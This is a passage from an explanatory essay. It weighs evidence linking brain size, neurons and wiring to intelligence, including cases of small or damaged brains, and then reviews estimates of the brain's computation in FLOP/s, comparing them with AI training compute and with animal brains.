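Scans can't show individual neurons, but surgery sometimes gives researchers access to living human tissue. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) used healthy temporal lobe tissue that surgeons had to remove from patients, many with epilepsy, to reach a diseased area underneath. The patients had taken IQ tests before their operations. The researchers kept slices of the tissue alive, recorded electrical signals from single neurons and reconstructed the shapes of their dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons.

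Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer and more complex dendrites. Their neurons also produced sharper electrical pulses when firing repeatedly, while the neurons of patients with lower IQs slowed down more. In a computer model, larger dendrites made the pulses start faster, which let a neuron follow rapid changes in its input more precisely. A brain with such neurons might process more information per second without having more neurons.

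The sample was small, and the patients had neurological diseases, so the result needs replication. Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues (2022) found the same relation in further work on the left temporal lobe. Patients with higher IQs had thicker cortex there, with larger neurons whose pulses stayed fast. But this work came from the same laboratory and also used surgical patients, so it is not a fully independent check.

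Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences in intelligence*, studied healthy people instead. They used a kind of MRI that tracks how water moves in the brain. Water moves differently inside dendrites, the thin branches of neurons, than in open space, so they could estimate how densely dendrites fill the tissue and how much they fan out. Among 259 people, those who did better on a test of abstract reasoning tended to have sparser and less branched dendrites. They found the same pattern in 498 people from another project. They suggest that intelligent brains solve problems with fewer, better-organised connections.

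The two findings may be compatible, even though one links higher intelligence to more dendrite and the other to less. The surgical studies measured the size of individual neurons in one part of the cortex, while the scans measured how much branching there was in a given volume across the whole cortex. A brain with larger neurons could have fewer of them in each cubic millimetre. But the scans measure dendrites only indirectly, and nobody has yet compared both measures in the same people, so it is too early to say whether more or less branching makes people more intelligent.

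Connections between regions also predict intelligence. Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity in 884 people at rest and measured which regions became active together. From these patterns, they predicted about 20 percent of the variation in the general factor among people whose scores they had held back, about three times as much as brain volume usually explains. This supports the wiring view, although patterns of activity could result from how someone thinks as well as cause it.

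*Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* (2023) examined genetic data, brain measures and test scores together. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The researchers found that differences in the structure of certain brain regions, and in how efficiently the regions connect, statistically accounted for part of the relation between these scores and intelligence. When they analysed all the brain measures at once, fewer remained important, and most of those were surface areas of particular parts of the cortex. They warn that their sample was small for the number of measures.

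No published study appears to have compared individual people's neuron counts with their IQs, which would test the neuron-count view directly. Both the isotropic fractionator and stereology require a dead brain, and few donors have taken a good IQ test while healthy. Volume is a poor substitute for a count, as the study of 19 mice showed.

The closest evidence gives the neuron-count view little support. Heyer and colleagues found that the layers of cortex that were thicker in patients with higher IQs had fewer neurons per cubic millimetre. This suggests that some of the extra volume in those patients' brains came from larger cells rather than more of them. It doesn't show that they had fewer neurons in total, because the thicker layers could make up for the lower density.

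Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) used stereology to count neurons in the neocortex of 94 people after death. They estimated an average of about 23 billion in men and 19 billion in women, and found that body size did not explain the difference. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence among people, men should have noticeably higher IQ scores on average, but they do not. A difference of several billion cortical neurons, more than a macaque has in its entire cortex, therefore seems to make little or no difference to average IQ. The researchers had no IQ scores for the people whose neurons they counted, so neuron number could still matter among people of the same sex.

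## Capable people with small or damaged brains

A correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ leaves room for many exceptions. Some people with very small or badly damaged brains have led ordinary or even distinguished lives, and writers who doubt that brain size matters often cite them. Such a case is informative only if someone measured both how much brain tissue the person had and how well they could think. In the most famous cases, at least one measurement is missing or doubtful.

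### The brains of famous people

The French novelist Anatole France won the Nobel Prize in 1921 and died three years later, aged 80. His brain weighed 36 ounces, or about 1,020 grams, according to *Great Writer's Brain* (1927), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press on what three doctors told the French Academy of Medicine. *Illustrated Encyclopedia of Human Anatomic Variation*, by Bergman, Afifi and Miyauchi, gives 1,040 grams.

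These figures make his brain seem smaller than it was for most of his life. *Heads and Brains*, a 1939 article in the Auckland Star, gives its weight as 1,017 grams, compared with an average of 1,409 for a Frenchman, and suggests two corrections. It adds 60 grams because brains lose about a gram a year after the age of 20, and another 60 because the doctors left out the membranes around the brain. As a young man, France would then have had a brain of about 1,137 grams, 19 percent below average. If the standard deviation among men is 8 percent, that is about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 3.5 before the corrections.

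The doctors thought an unusually large area of grey matter had made up for the low weight. They knew whose brain it was when they looked for an explanation, so their conclusion is weak evidence. France also never took an IQ test. He was obviously a gifted writer, but he might not have done well on every kind of mental test.

According to *Do Big Brains Mean Ability* (1929), the anatomist Arthur Keith said that Anatole France's brain had surprised the profession, although he could name other able men with small heads, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Most lists of famous people's brains include more large ones than small ones. Bergman and his colleagues give brain weights for 21 notable men, from France's, the lightest, to the novelist Ivan Turgenev's, at 2,012 grams. They consider 1,200 to 1,400 grams usual, and 14 of the brains weigh more than that while only two weigh less. Albert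 Einstein's brain, at 1,230 grams, was near the bottom of the usual range.

Such lists are poor evidence that genius needs a large brain. One of the 21 is Dante, who died in 1321, so his figure must be an estimate, presumably from his skull. Eminent men may also have been taller and better fed than average, which would have given them larger brains regardless of their ability.

### Microcephaly and a rare form of dwarfism

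Doctors diagnose microcephaly from the circumference of the head, which is only a rough guide to brain size. The usual threshold is two standard deviations below the mean for a child's age and sex, and about 2 percent of people fall below it, according to the review *Microcephaly*. Some researchers use three standard deviations, and about 0.1 percent of people fall below that. *The molecular landscape of ASPM mutations in primary microcephaly* reports that half of the children below the two-deviation threshold have normal intelligence, while most people below the three-deviation threshold have an intellectual disability.

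*Genetic diagnosis of fetal microcephaly at a single tertiary center in China* followed children diagnosed with microcephaly before birth. Of the 129 living children, 93 had an intellectual disability and 36, or 28 percent, did not. Children with more severe microcephaly tended to have worse disabilities. But the median age at the last test was about four, when scores are a poor guide to adult ability. The results are also hard to interpret because the researchers classed 75 of the 93 disabilities as mild but reported a median score of 34, far below the usual IQ range for mild disability of 50 to 70.

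These proportions do not isolate the effect of a small brain, because a mutation or infection that stops the brain from growing may also disrupt its structure. *International consensus recommendations on the diagnostic work-up for malformations of cortical development* states that head size alone can't predict how a child will do, and that the outcome depends largely on the cause and on how the brain looks on a scan. Many studies also mix children who are small all over with children for whom only the head is small, though the two groups have different outlooks.

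Clinics also see the children who have problems, while a child with a small head who does well at school may never meet a specialist. The diagnosis can change with time. *Head Circumference and Neurocognitive Outcomes* (Millichap, 2015) summarises a study of 10,851 British children in which more than 15 percent shifted noticeably in head size relative to other children as they grew.

People with microcephalic osteodysplastic primordial dwarfism type II (MOPD II), a rare inherited condition, have very small brains. Rauch and colleagues (2008) traced the condition in 25 patients to faults in a single gene, PCNT, which cells need to divide properly. They reported that adults with MOPD II average about 100 centimetres tall and have near-normal intelligence, although their brains are the size of a three-month-old baby's, roughly half the normal adult size.

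MOPD II is a better test of how brain size affects intelligence than most microcephaly, because the brain is small without necessarily being badly malformed. Since the fault affects cell division, these brains probably have fewer neurons, not just smaller ones, though nobody seems to have counted them. But "near-normal" is a loose description, and other clinical reports describe abilities ranging from normal to intellectual disability. People with the condition also have very small bodies, so a larger share of the brain may be available for thinking, as in the comparison between women and men.

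### Hydrocephalus

In hydrocephalus, cerebrospinal fluid builds up in the ventricles, the cavities inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. John Lorber, a paediatrician at the University of Sheffield, used the new brain scanners of the 1970s to study about 600 people with the condition. His results are known mainly from "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", a 1980 news article in Science by Roger Lewin.

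Forsdyke (2014), in *Long-term memory*, accepts Lorber's results as reported. Fluid filled 95 percent of the skull in 60 of the patients, yet half of them had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student had only about a millimetre of tissue between the ventricles and the surface of the brain, compared with about 4.5 centimetres in a normal brain. He could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150.

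Lorber never published these observations in a scientific journal, as Discover's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* (2015) notes. Lewin did not report which IQ test the student took, or when. The anthropologist John Hawks later pointed out that half of all people have an IQ above 100 by definition. Lorber's figures therefore imply that losing nearly all of the brain makes no difference to a person's chance of an above-average IQ, although he also described many patients in the same group as severely disabled. Hawks also doubted that a scanner of that period could measure a layer one millimetre thick.

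A small error in that measurement would make a large difference. Suppose the brain is a ball of 1,200 millilitres, with a radius of 66 millimetres. A layer of tissue t millimetres thick around its outside then makes up this share of the volume:

share = 1 − (1 − t/66)³

A 1-millimetre layer is 4.5 percent of the ball's volume, which agrees with Lorber's description, but a 3-millimetre layer is 13 percent and a 5-millimetre layer is 21 percent. The cerebellum normally makes up about a tenth of the brain, so the student could have had 5 percent of a normal brain only if his cerebellum had shrunk too.

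Even an accurate measurement of thickness would not show how much tissue had been lost. A sheet of tissue becomes thinner when it stretches over a larger area, and pressure can squeeze fluid out of it and pack its cells more tightly. A baby's skull bones have not yet joined, so the head can expand to hold the extra fluid. If a skull grows to 3,000 millilitres and is 60 percent fluid, more than half of the brain would appear to be missing on a scan, but the skull would still hold 1,200 millilitres of tissue, a normal amount for an adult.

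Hydrocephalus destroys some brain tissue. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* attributes many of its effects to damage to the nerve fibres near the ventricles and to myelin, the fatty coating that helps fibres carry signals quickly. How badly someone is affected may therefore depend more on which connections survive than on how large the ventricles look. Studies of how ventricle size relates to ability have given conflicting results. Milder cases may have little effect on IQ. *Alterations in Cortical Thickness and White Matter Integrity* found thinner cortex in two regions in schoolchildren with mild to moderate hydrocephalus, but no difference in IQ from healthy children.

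The best-documented adult is a French civil servant whom Feuillet and colleagues described in the Lancet in 2007. He was 44, married with two children, and went to hospital with weakness in his left leg. Doctors had fitted a shunt, a tube to drain fluid from his brain, when he was six months old. Scans showed enormous ventricles with a thin layer of brain around them. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 percent of people's.

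This is a remarkable outcome for him, but it does not support Lorber's claim of an IQ of 126. Reville nevertheless says in an Irish Times article, *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all*, that Feuillet and colleagues confirmed Lorber's findings. The French team had not measured the man's brain volume either. Feuillet told New Scientist that they had estimated the reduction by eye, at more than 50 to 75 percent. Supporters of Lorber also cite a paper by de Oliveira and colleagues, but it was retracted because its authors had copied brain images from elsewhere and presented them as their own.

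If Lorber's sample was typical, there should be many more people like the student. Thirty of his 600 patients, or 5 percent, supposedly had a nearly empty skull and an above-average IQ. Hydrocephalus affects 0.5 to 1 in every 1,000 births, which implies one person like the student for every 20,000 to 40,000 births. Britain, with about 700,000 births a year, would gain 17 to 35 of them a year. Doctors now have far better scanners, but they have not reported anything like this number.

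One animal case avoids the doubts about Lorber's records but is a much more limited test of intelligence. *Life without a brain* (Ferris and colleagues, 2019) describes R222, a two-year-old laboratory rat whose severe hydrocephalus went unnoticed until a routine scan. Its weight and general health were normal, and it did as well as other rats on a test of spatial memory. But a laboratory rat has food within reach and no predators, so R222 could have had serious weaknesses that never mattered in its cage.

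People whose brain tissue really is missing do far worse than Lorber's student. Babies with hydranencephaly are born with fluid in place of most of both cerebral hemispheres. McAbee and colleagues (2000) described long-term survivors who were profoundly disabled. One turned his head towards sounds and music but needed a feeding tube, and another showed no clear awareness of his surroundings.

### Living with one hemisphere

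Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually in childhood, to stop severe epilepsy. The amount of lost tissue is much clearer in these patients than in people with hydrocephalus. Most have some lasting weakness on the side of the body opposite the surgery, but their mental abilities vary widely. Devlin and colleagues (2003) followed 33 patients, mostly young children, and found no large change in cognition after surgery. Most already had serious developmental delays, and years of seizures had damaged the hemisphere they lost, so the operation did not remove half of a healthy brain. Moosa and colleagues (2013) reported that only five of 24 adult patients had paid work.

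Kliemann and colleagues (2019) studied only high-functioning patients. They scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years, and compared them with healthy adults. Brain regions that work together tend to become active together, even at rest, and researchers call such a group a network. Activity within each network was about as well coordinated in the patients as in the healthy adults. Connections between different networks were stronger in the patients, which may be how one hemisphere makes up for the loss of the other. Social understanding is a particularly demanding test of a single hemisphere because it normally draws on regions on both sides of the brain (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021, *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere*).

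A similar change can happen in an adult. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres following a massive stroke. All seven networks they examined in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than in 20 healthy people. But he had learned to speak, read and work before the stroke, when he had both hemispheres. His recovery shows that one hemisphere can be enough to keep such abilities, though keeping them may take less tissue than acquiring them did.

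Normal-looking networks are not proof of normal thinking. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* that one of these networks stays active even in a hemisphere that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain. That hemisphere can't guide what the patient says or does. Patients' daily functioning and test results are therefore better evidence of their abilities than their scans are.

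Some people with only one cerebral hemisphere hold conversations, read and have jobs. A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so one hemisphere has about 8 billion, close to the 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee's whole cortex. This comparison is rough, because nobody has counted these patients' neurons and estimates for healthy people vary by a factor of two. But if it is even approximately right, the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain why people have language and chimpanzees don't. A hemisphere with human wiring, in a person who grew up among people who talk, can do things that an ape's cortex with a similar number of neurons can't.

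### Born without a cerebellum

A few people have grown up without a cerebellum. Yu and colleagues (2015) described a 24-year-old Chinese woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked alone until she was seven, and she had never walked steadily. But her doctors judged her mental impairment to be mild, and she was married with a daughter.

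The cerebellum normally holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Without one, she probably had around 17 billion, or 20 percent of the usual number. That is well below a chimpanzee's total of about 28 billion, although she could speak and raise a child.

Her case independently supports Herculano-Houzel's decision to leave out the cerebellum when comparing elephants with people, because it suggests that most cerebellar neurons contribute little to general intelligence. They probably contribute something, given her late speech and mild impairment. Her doctors' description is also less precise than a full set of IQ tests would have been.

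### How many exceptions to expect

People with small brains and high IQs would exist even if brain volume had exactly the effect that the correlation implies. Suppose that volume and IQ are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.24. For someone whose brain volume is z standard deviations from the mean:

expected IQ = 100 + 0.24 × 15 × z

IQs vary around this value with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.24²), or 14.6 points. If z is −2.5, slightly lower than the corrected figure for Anatole France, the expected IQ is 91. An IQ of 100 is 9 points, or 0.62 standard deviations, above that, and about 27 percent of people with brains that small would reach it.

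| Brain volume relative to the mean | Expected IQ | IQ below 70 | IQ of 100 or more | IQ of 115 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 2% | 50% | 15% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 93 | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| 2.5 standard deviations below | 91 | 7% | 27% | 5% |
| 3 standard deviations below | 89 | 9% | 23% | 4% |

About 0.6 percent of people would have brains at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean size. In a country of 50 million adults, that is about 310,000 people, of whom roughly 13,000 would have an IQ of at least 115 and 900 an IQ of at least 130. It would therefore be easy to find examples of highly intelligent people with very small brains. With the higher correlation of 0.40 that Gignac and Bates prefer, a person with a brain 2.5 standard deviations below the mean would have a 1.5 percent chance of an IQ of at least 115, down from 5 percent, but there would still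 be thousands of people with brains this small and IQs that high.

On the same assumptions, about one in 900 people with an IQ of at least 130 would have a brain as small as France's, relative to others of the same sex. Anatomists have weighed far fewer than 900 famous people's brains, so finding one this small was unlikely but not extraordinary, and a single case does little to weaken a correlation measured in tens of thousands of people.

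The assumption of normality fails for people whose brains are small because of disease. The table predicts that no more than about one in ten people with brains two or three standard deviations below the mean would have an IQ below 70. But about half of children with heads that small have an intellectual disability, according to the ASPM study. Head circumference is not the same as brain volume, and some of the children come from clinics, but these differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. People with very small heads probably fall into two groups. Some are at the low end of ordinary variation, where the table may be about right, and others have a condition that has harmed the brain in several ways at once.

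The formula is no use for the most extreme cases. If the standard deviation is 8 percent, a brain 95 percent smaller than average would be about 12 standard deviations below the mean, and the formula would give an expected IQ of 57. No healthy person has a brain anywhere near that small, so there is no reason to think the linear relationship continues that far. The formula also treats volume as a proxy for everything that normally varies with it, but removing a hemisphere reduces volume in a completely different way.

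### How much brain is enough

Cases of MOPD II suggest that half the usual brain volume can support near-normal intelligence, and some people with one hemisphere can converse and hold a job with about half the usual cortex. Human thought therefore seems to require at most about half the usual amount of brain tissue. The case of Lorber's student would lower that limit to about a twentieth, but nobody can check how much brain he had.

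Well-documented cases of people with half a brain, or half a cortex, give no good reason to think the other half is useless. Many of these people have difficulties that a short conversation would not reveal, and a person can manage familiar work while struggling with unfamiliar problems. Abilities that take a whole brain to learn, or that few people ever develop, might need more tissue than everyday life does.

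Selection biases the evidence in both directions. Doctors are more likely to publish a case in which a patient with half a brain holds a job than one in which the patient is severely disabled, and newspapers repeat the most surprising versions. But clinics rarely see healthy people with small brains, since nobody has a reason to scan them, so clinical series make small brains look more harmful than they are.

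Large scanning projects avoid most of this because they recruit people without knowing their brain size. If brain volumes are normally distributed, the 18,426 people in the UK Biobank analysis should include about 115 with volumes at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Volunteers tend to be healthier than average, but their test scores would be a better guide to life with a small brain than the famous cases are.

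## Turning brains into estimates of computation

To compare a brain with a computer, we need to know how many FLOP/s it would take to do what the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software.

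He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need fewer. His estimates are therefore a version of the ceiling described earlier. They vary so widely that he gives them in powers of ten, where 10^15 is a million billion and 10^16 is ten times that.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate each process that neurons use to communicate:

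total FLOP/s = passing signals across synapses + deciding when to fire + learning + other signals

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses and affects the neurons on the other side. The cost of imitating this is:

number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Many earlier estimates used about 100 spikes a second. This is almost certainly too high, because Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

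In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate that with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP, which allows for complications such as how a spike's effect changes over the following milliseconds. The total for synapses is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but deciding when each neuron fires may still take considerable computation. A simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, even if the neuron fires only once in that time. The amount of computation depends on how detailed the model of the neuron has to be.

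| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of an artificial network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network trained to copy one cortical neuron | 10 million every millisecond | 10^21 |

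Carlsmith uses the first three models for his range. The last comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network could predict its output. If every neuron needs a seven-layer network, the brain needs 10,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith's upper estimate.

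He gives this result little weight, because it came from a single new study and a smaller network might have worked as well. He also points out that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to try to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a seven-layer network can.

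The shape of neurons is another reason to expect that less computation is needed. Inputs arrive on branching dendrites, and each branch can process its own inputs before passing on the result. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each further processing step takes 10. Adding all the inputs and processing the sum once takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing them among ten branches, which each process their own sum before the results are added and processed again, takes 1,120, only 11 percent more. But the increase depends on how often the branches need updating. If a computer had to update hundreds of branches in every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, the computation required could rise a hundredfold or more.

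The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP for it per spike at each synapse. The low end of this range is similar to what learning adds in artificial networks, where the usual training method roughly doubles the computation of each step. He expects other signals to add little computation, since most are slower or less precise. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical that spreads to many cells at once.

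Together, these computing requirements leave the range at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Whether an expert finds this range plausible depends partly on where they start. Some start with simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that the brain needs anything more complex, while others start with the full chemistry of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out.

Neuroscience can't yet settle how much computation a brain performs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, so even with a perfect estimate of FLOP/s, an engineer would not know how to build a mind.

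### Comparing brain regions, energy and communication

Another approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose work a program can already do. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10^9 calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Others have used programs that locate sounds, recognise speech or translate text, and most of these estimates fall between 10^12 and 10^15.

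The result depends on whether the program does the same work as the retina. Some newer models predict the activity of individual retinal cells more closely, but need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. About a million cells send signals from the retina to the brain. If each needed its own model, the retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s, and Moravec's scaling would put the whole brain at 10^18. The retina also may not be representative of the rest of the brain, so Carlsmith gives this method less weight.

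Physics sets a much higher limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least this much energy:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase a bit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Anders Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and estimated 1.6 × 10^22.

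If a computer needs no more than about one FLOP to replace each erased bit, this limit on erased bits is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed. The argument isn't conclusive, because the principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more. The true figure is probably far lower, since Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and neurons use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within the range estimated by counting spikes. The agreement may be partly luck, because a bit isn't equivalent to a FLOP.

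For the communication method, AI Impacts estimated how many messages the brain's parts exchange and multiplied this by the computation that a few existing computers performed per message, about 600 FLOP. The result was 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Carlsmith discussed this approach and the energy limit with Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, but did not vet the communication estimates. They may well be too high, because a brain may do less computation per message than a computer does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) supports this by citing a finding that about 95 percent of the energy the brain uses for signalling and computing goes to communication.

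| Method | Estimated FLOP/s | How much Carlsmith relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | Most |
| Scaling up from one region | 10^12 to 10^15 in most earlier estimates | Less |
| Physical limit on energy | No more than about 10^22 | As a ceiling |
| Communication within the brain | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Very little |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. He puts the chance that matching it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. A computer with enough FLOP/s could still lack the memory or bandwidth it needs.

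### What later estimates have changed

More recent estimates have not narrowed the range. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, still uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to forecast how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

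*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also begins with 10^15 but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 for a machine doing the hardest human tasks, on the grounds that brains are very efficient and a machine might need more computation for the same work. The increase is a guess about future machines rather than a new measurement of the brain, and the model allows for the estimate to be 100 times too high or too low.

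*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which describes a computer design modelled on neurons, gives much higher estimates for the human brain. One method gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and another gives 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires, and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second.

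That is the fastest a neuron could fire, and no brain has the energy to fire all its neurons that fast. With an average rate of once a second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14, close to Carlsmith's central figure. The higher estimate is therefore not a good reason to think Carlsmith's is too low, though a maximum rate might be appropriate for comparing a brain with a chip's advertised top speed.

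### Thirty years of thinking

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain's total over 30 years would be:

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds = 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These are outside estimates, and others differ. *GATE* cites 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, half Epoch AI's estimate.

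| FLOP/s assumed for the brain | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training compared with 30 years of a brain | Grok 4's training compared with 30 years of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 2,100 times | 53,000 times |
| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 21 times | 530 times |
| 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 0.2 times | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^29 | 0.00002 times | 0.0005 times |

On the central estimate, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a brain performs by age 30. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person but was much worse at many things that people learn easily. So if the estimate is right, 30 years' worth of a brain's computation isn't enough to produce general intelligence with the methods OpenAI used. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead, training GPT-4 took only a fifth as much computation as a brain performs by age 30, and its weaknesses would be less surprising.

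### From a person to a raven

The obvious way to estimate the computation in another species' brain is to assume that each of its neurons does as much as a human neuron. A raven has 2.2 billion neurons and a person 86 billion, so a raven's brain would need 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If we count only the 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's pallium and the 16.3 billion in the human cortex, the estimate is 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost three times as much.

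| Animal | FLOP/s, scaled by all neurons | FLOP/s, scaled by neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Chimpanzee | 3.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| Raven | 2.6 × 10^13 | 7.4 × 10^13 |
| African elephant | 3.0 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

For the elephant, estimates based on total neurons and on cortical neurons differ by a factor of nine, and only the total count puts it above a person. Carlsmith's main method doesn't clearly favour either count. Most neurons in the human cerebellum are tiny cells with only about four or five inputs each, so the cortex has a much larger share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. Counting cortical neurons is therefore better for estimating the computation needed for signals at synapses. But if a computer has to check every neuron each millisecond, small cells take as much computation as large ones, and the total count is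 better.

Neither count is reliable if neurons in different species do different amounts of computation. A milligram of a carrion crow's pallium has about seven times as many neurons as a milligram of human grey matter. If both tissues have the same number of synapses per milligram, a crow neuron has about a seventh as many synapses as a human neuron. Applying that ratio to the raven would cut the higher estimate from 7.4 × 10^13 to about 10^13 FLOP/s. Scaling by brain mass, which is 14 grams for a raven and 1,300 for a person, gives roughly the same figure.

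A correction based on energy use would be smaller. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as the average mammal's, so if computation were proportional to energy, the raven's range would fall to between 9 × 10^12 and 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But shorter fibres could let a bird's neuron send the same signals using less energy, and Carlsmith treats energy as only a rough guide to computation even within the human brain. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate for a raven's brain ranges from about 10^13 to 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, before allowing for the much larger uncertainty in the human figure.

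### Whether to subtract control of the body

A program that writes proofs doesn't need to breathe or keep its balance, so it might make sense to subtract the computation a brain spends on these things. The cerebellum is the natural part to exclude first, because it holds about 80 percent of a person's neurons and a woman born without one still learned to speak. Excluding it would greatly lower the estimate for an elephant, which has nearly all of its neurons there.

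The correction matters less for people and ravens. If most of the computation happens at synapses, leaving out the human cerebellum lowers the estimate by much less than 80 percent, because many of its neurons have few inputs. In corvids, the associative areas hold about four-fifths of the pallium's neurons, so leaving out the sensory and motor areas would lower an estimate based on the pallium by only about a fifth.

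It is also unclear how much of the brain's computation a general intelligence would need. People use vision to read diagrams and imagined movement to plan physical tasks, and a machine doing the same work would need some equivalent. Excluding half of the brain's computation would only halve the human estimate, while Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000.

### Running a system and training it

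All these FLOP/s figures are for running a brain that has already developed. Training is separate and usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have supplied the 10^15 that he thinks is probably enough to run a human-level system, but nobody knew what software to run on them.

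In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation training would take. One could compare training to the computation a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. But evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, whereas engineers start with an untrained network. Another option is to count the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals living alongside them. If those animals together performed 10^25 FLOP/s for a billion years, the total would be about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure of roughly 10^41.

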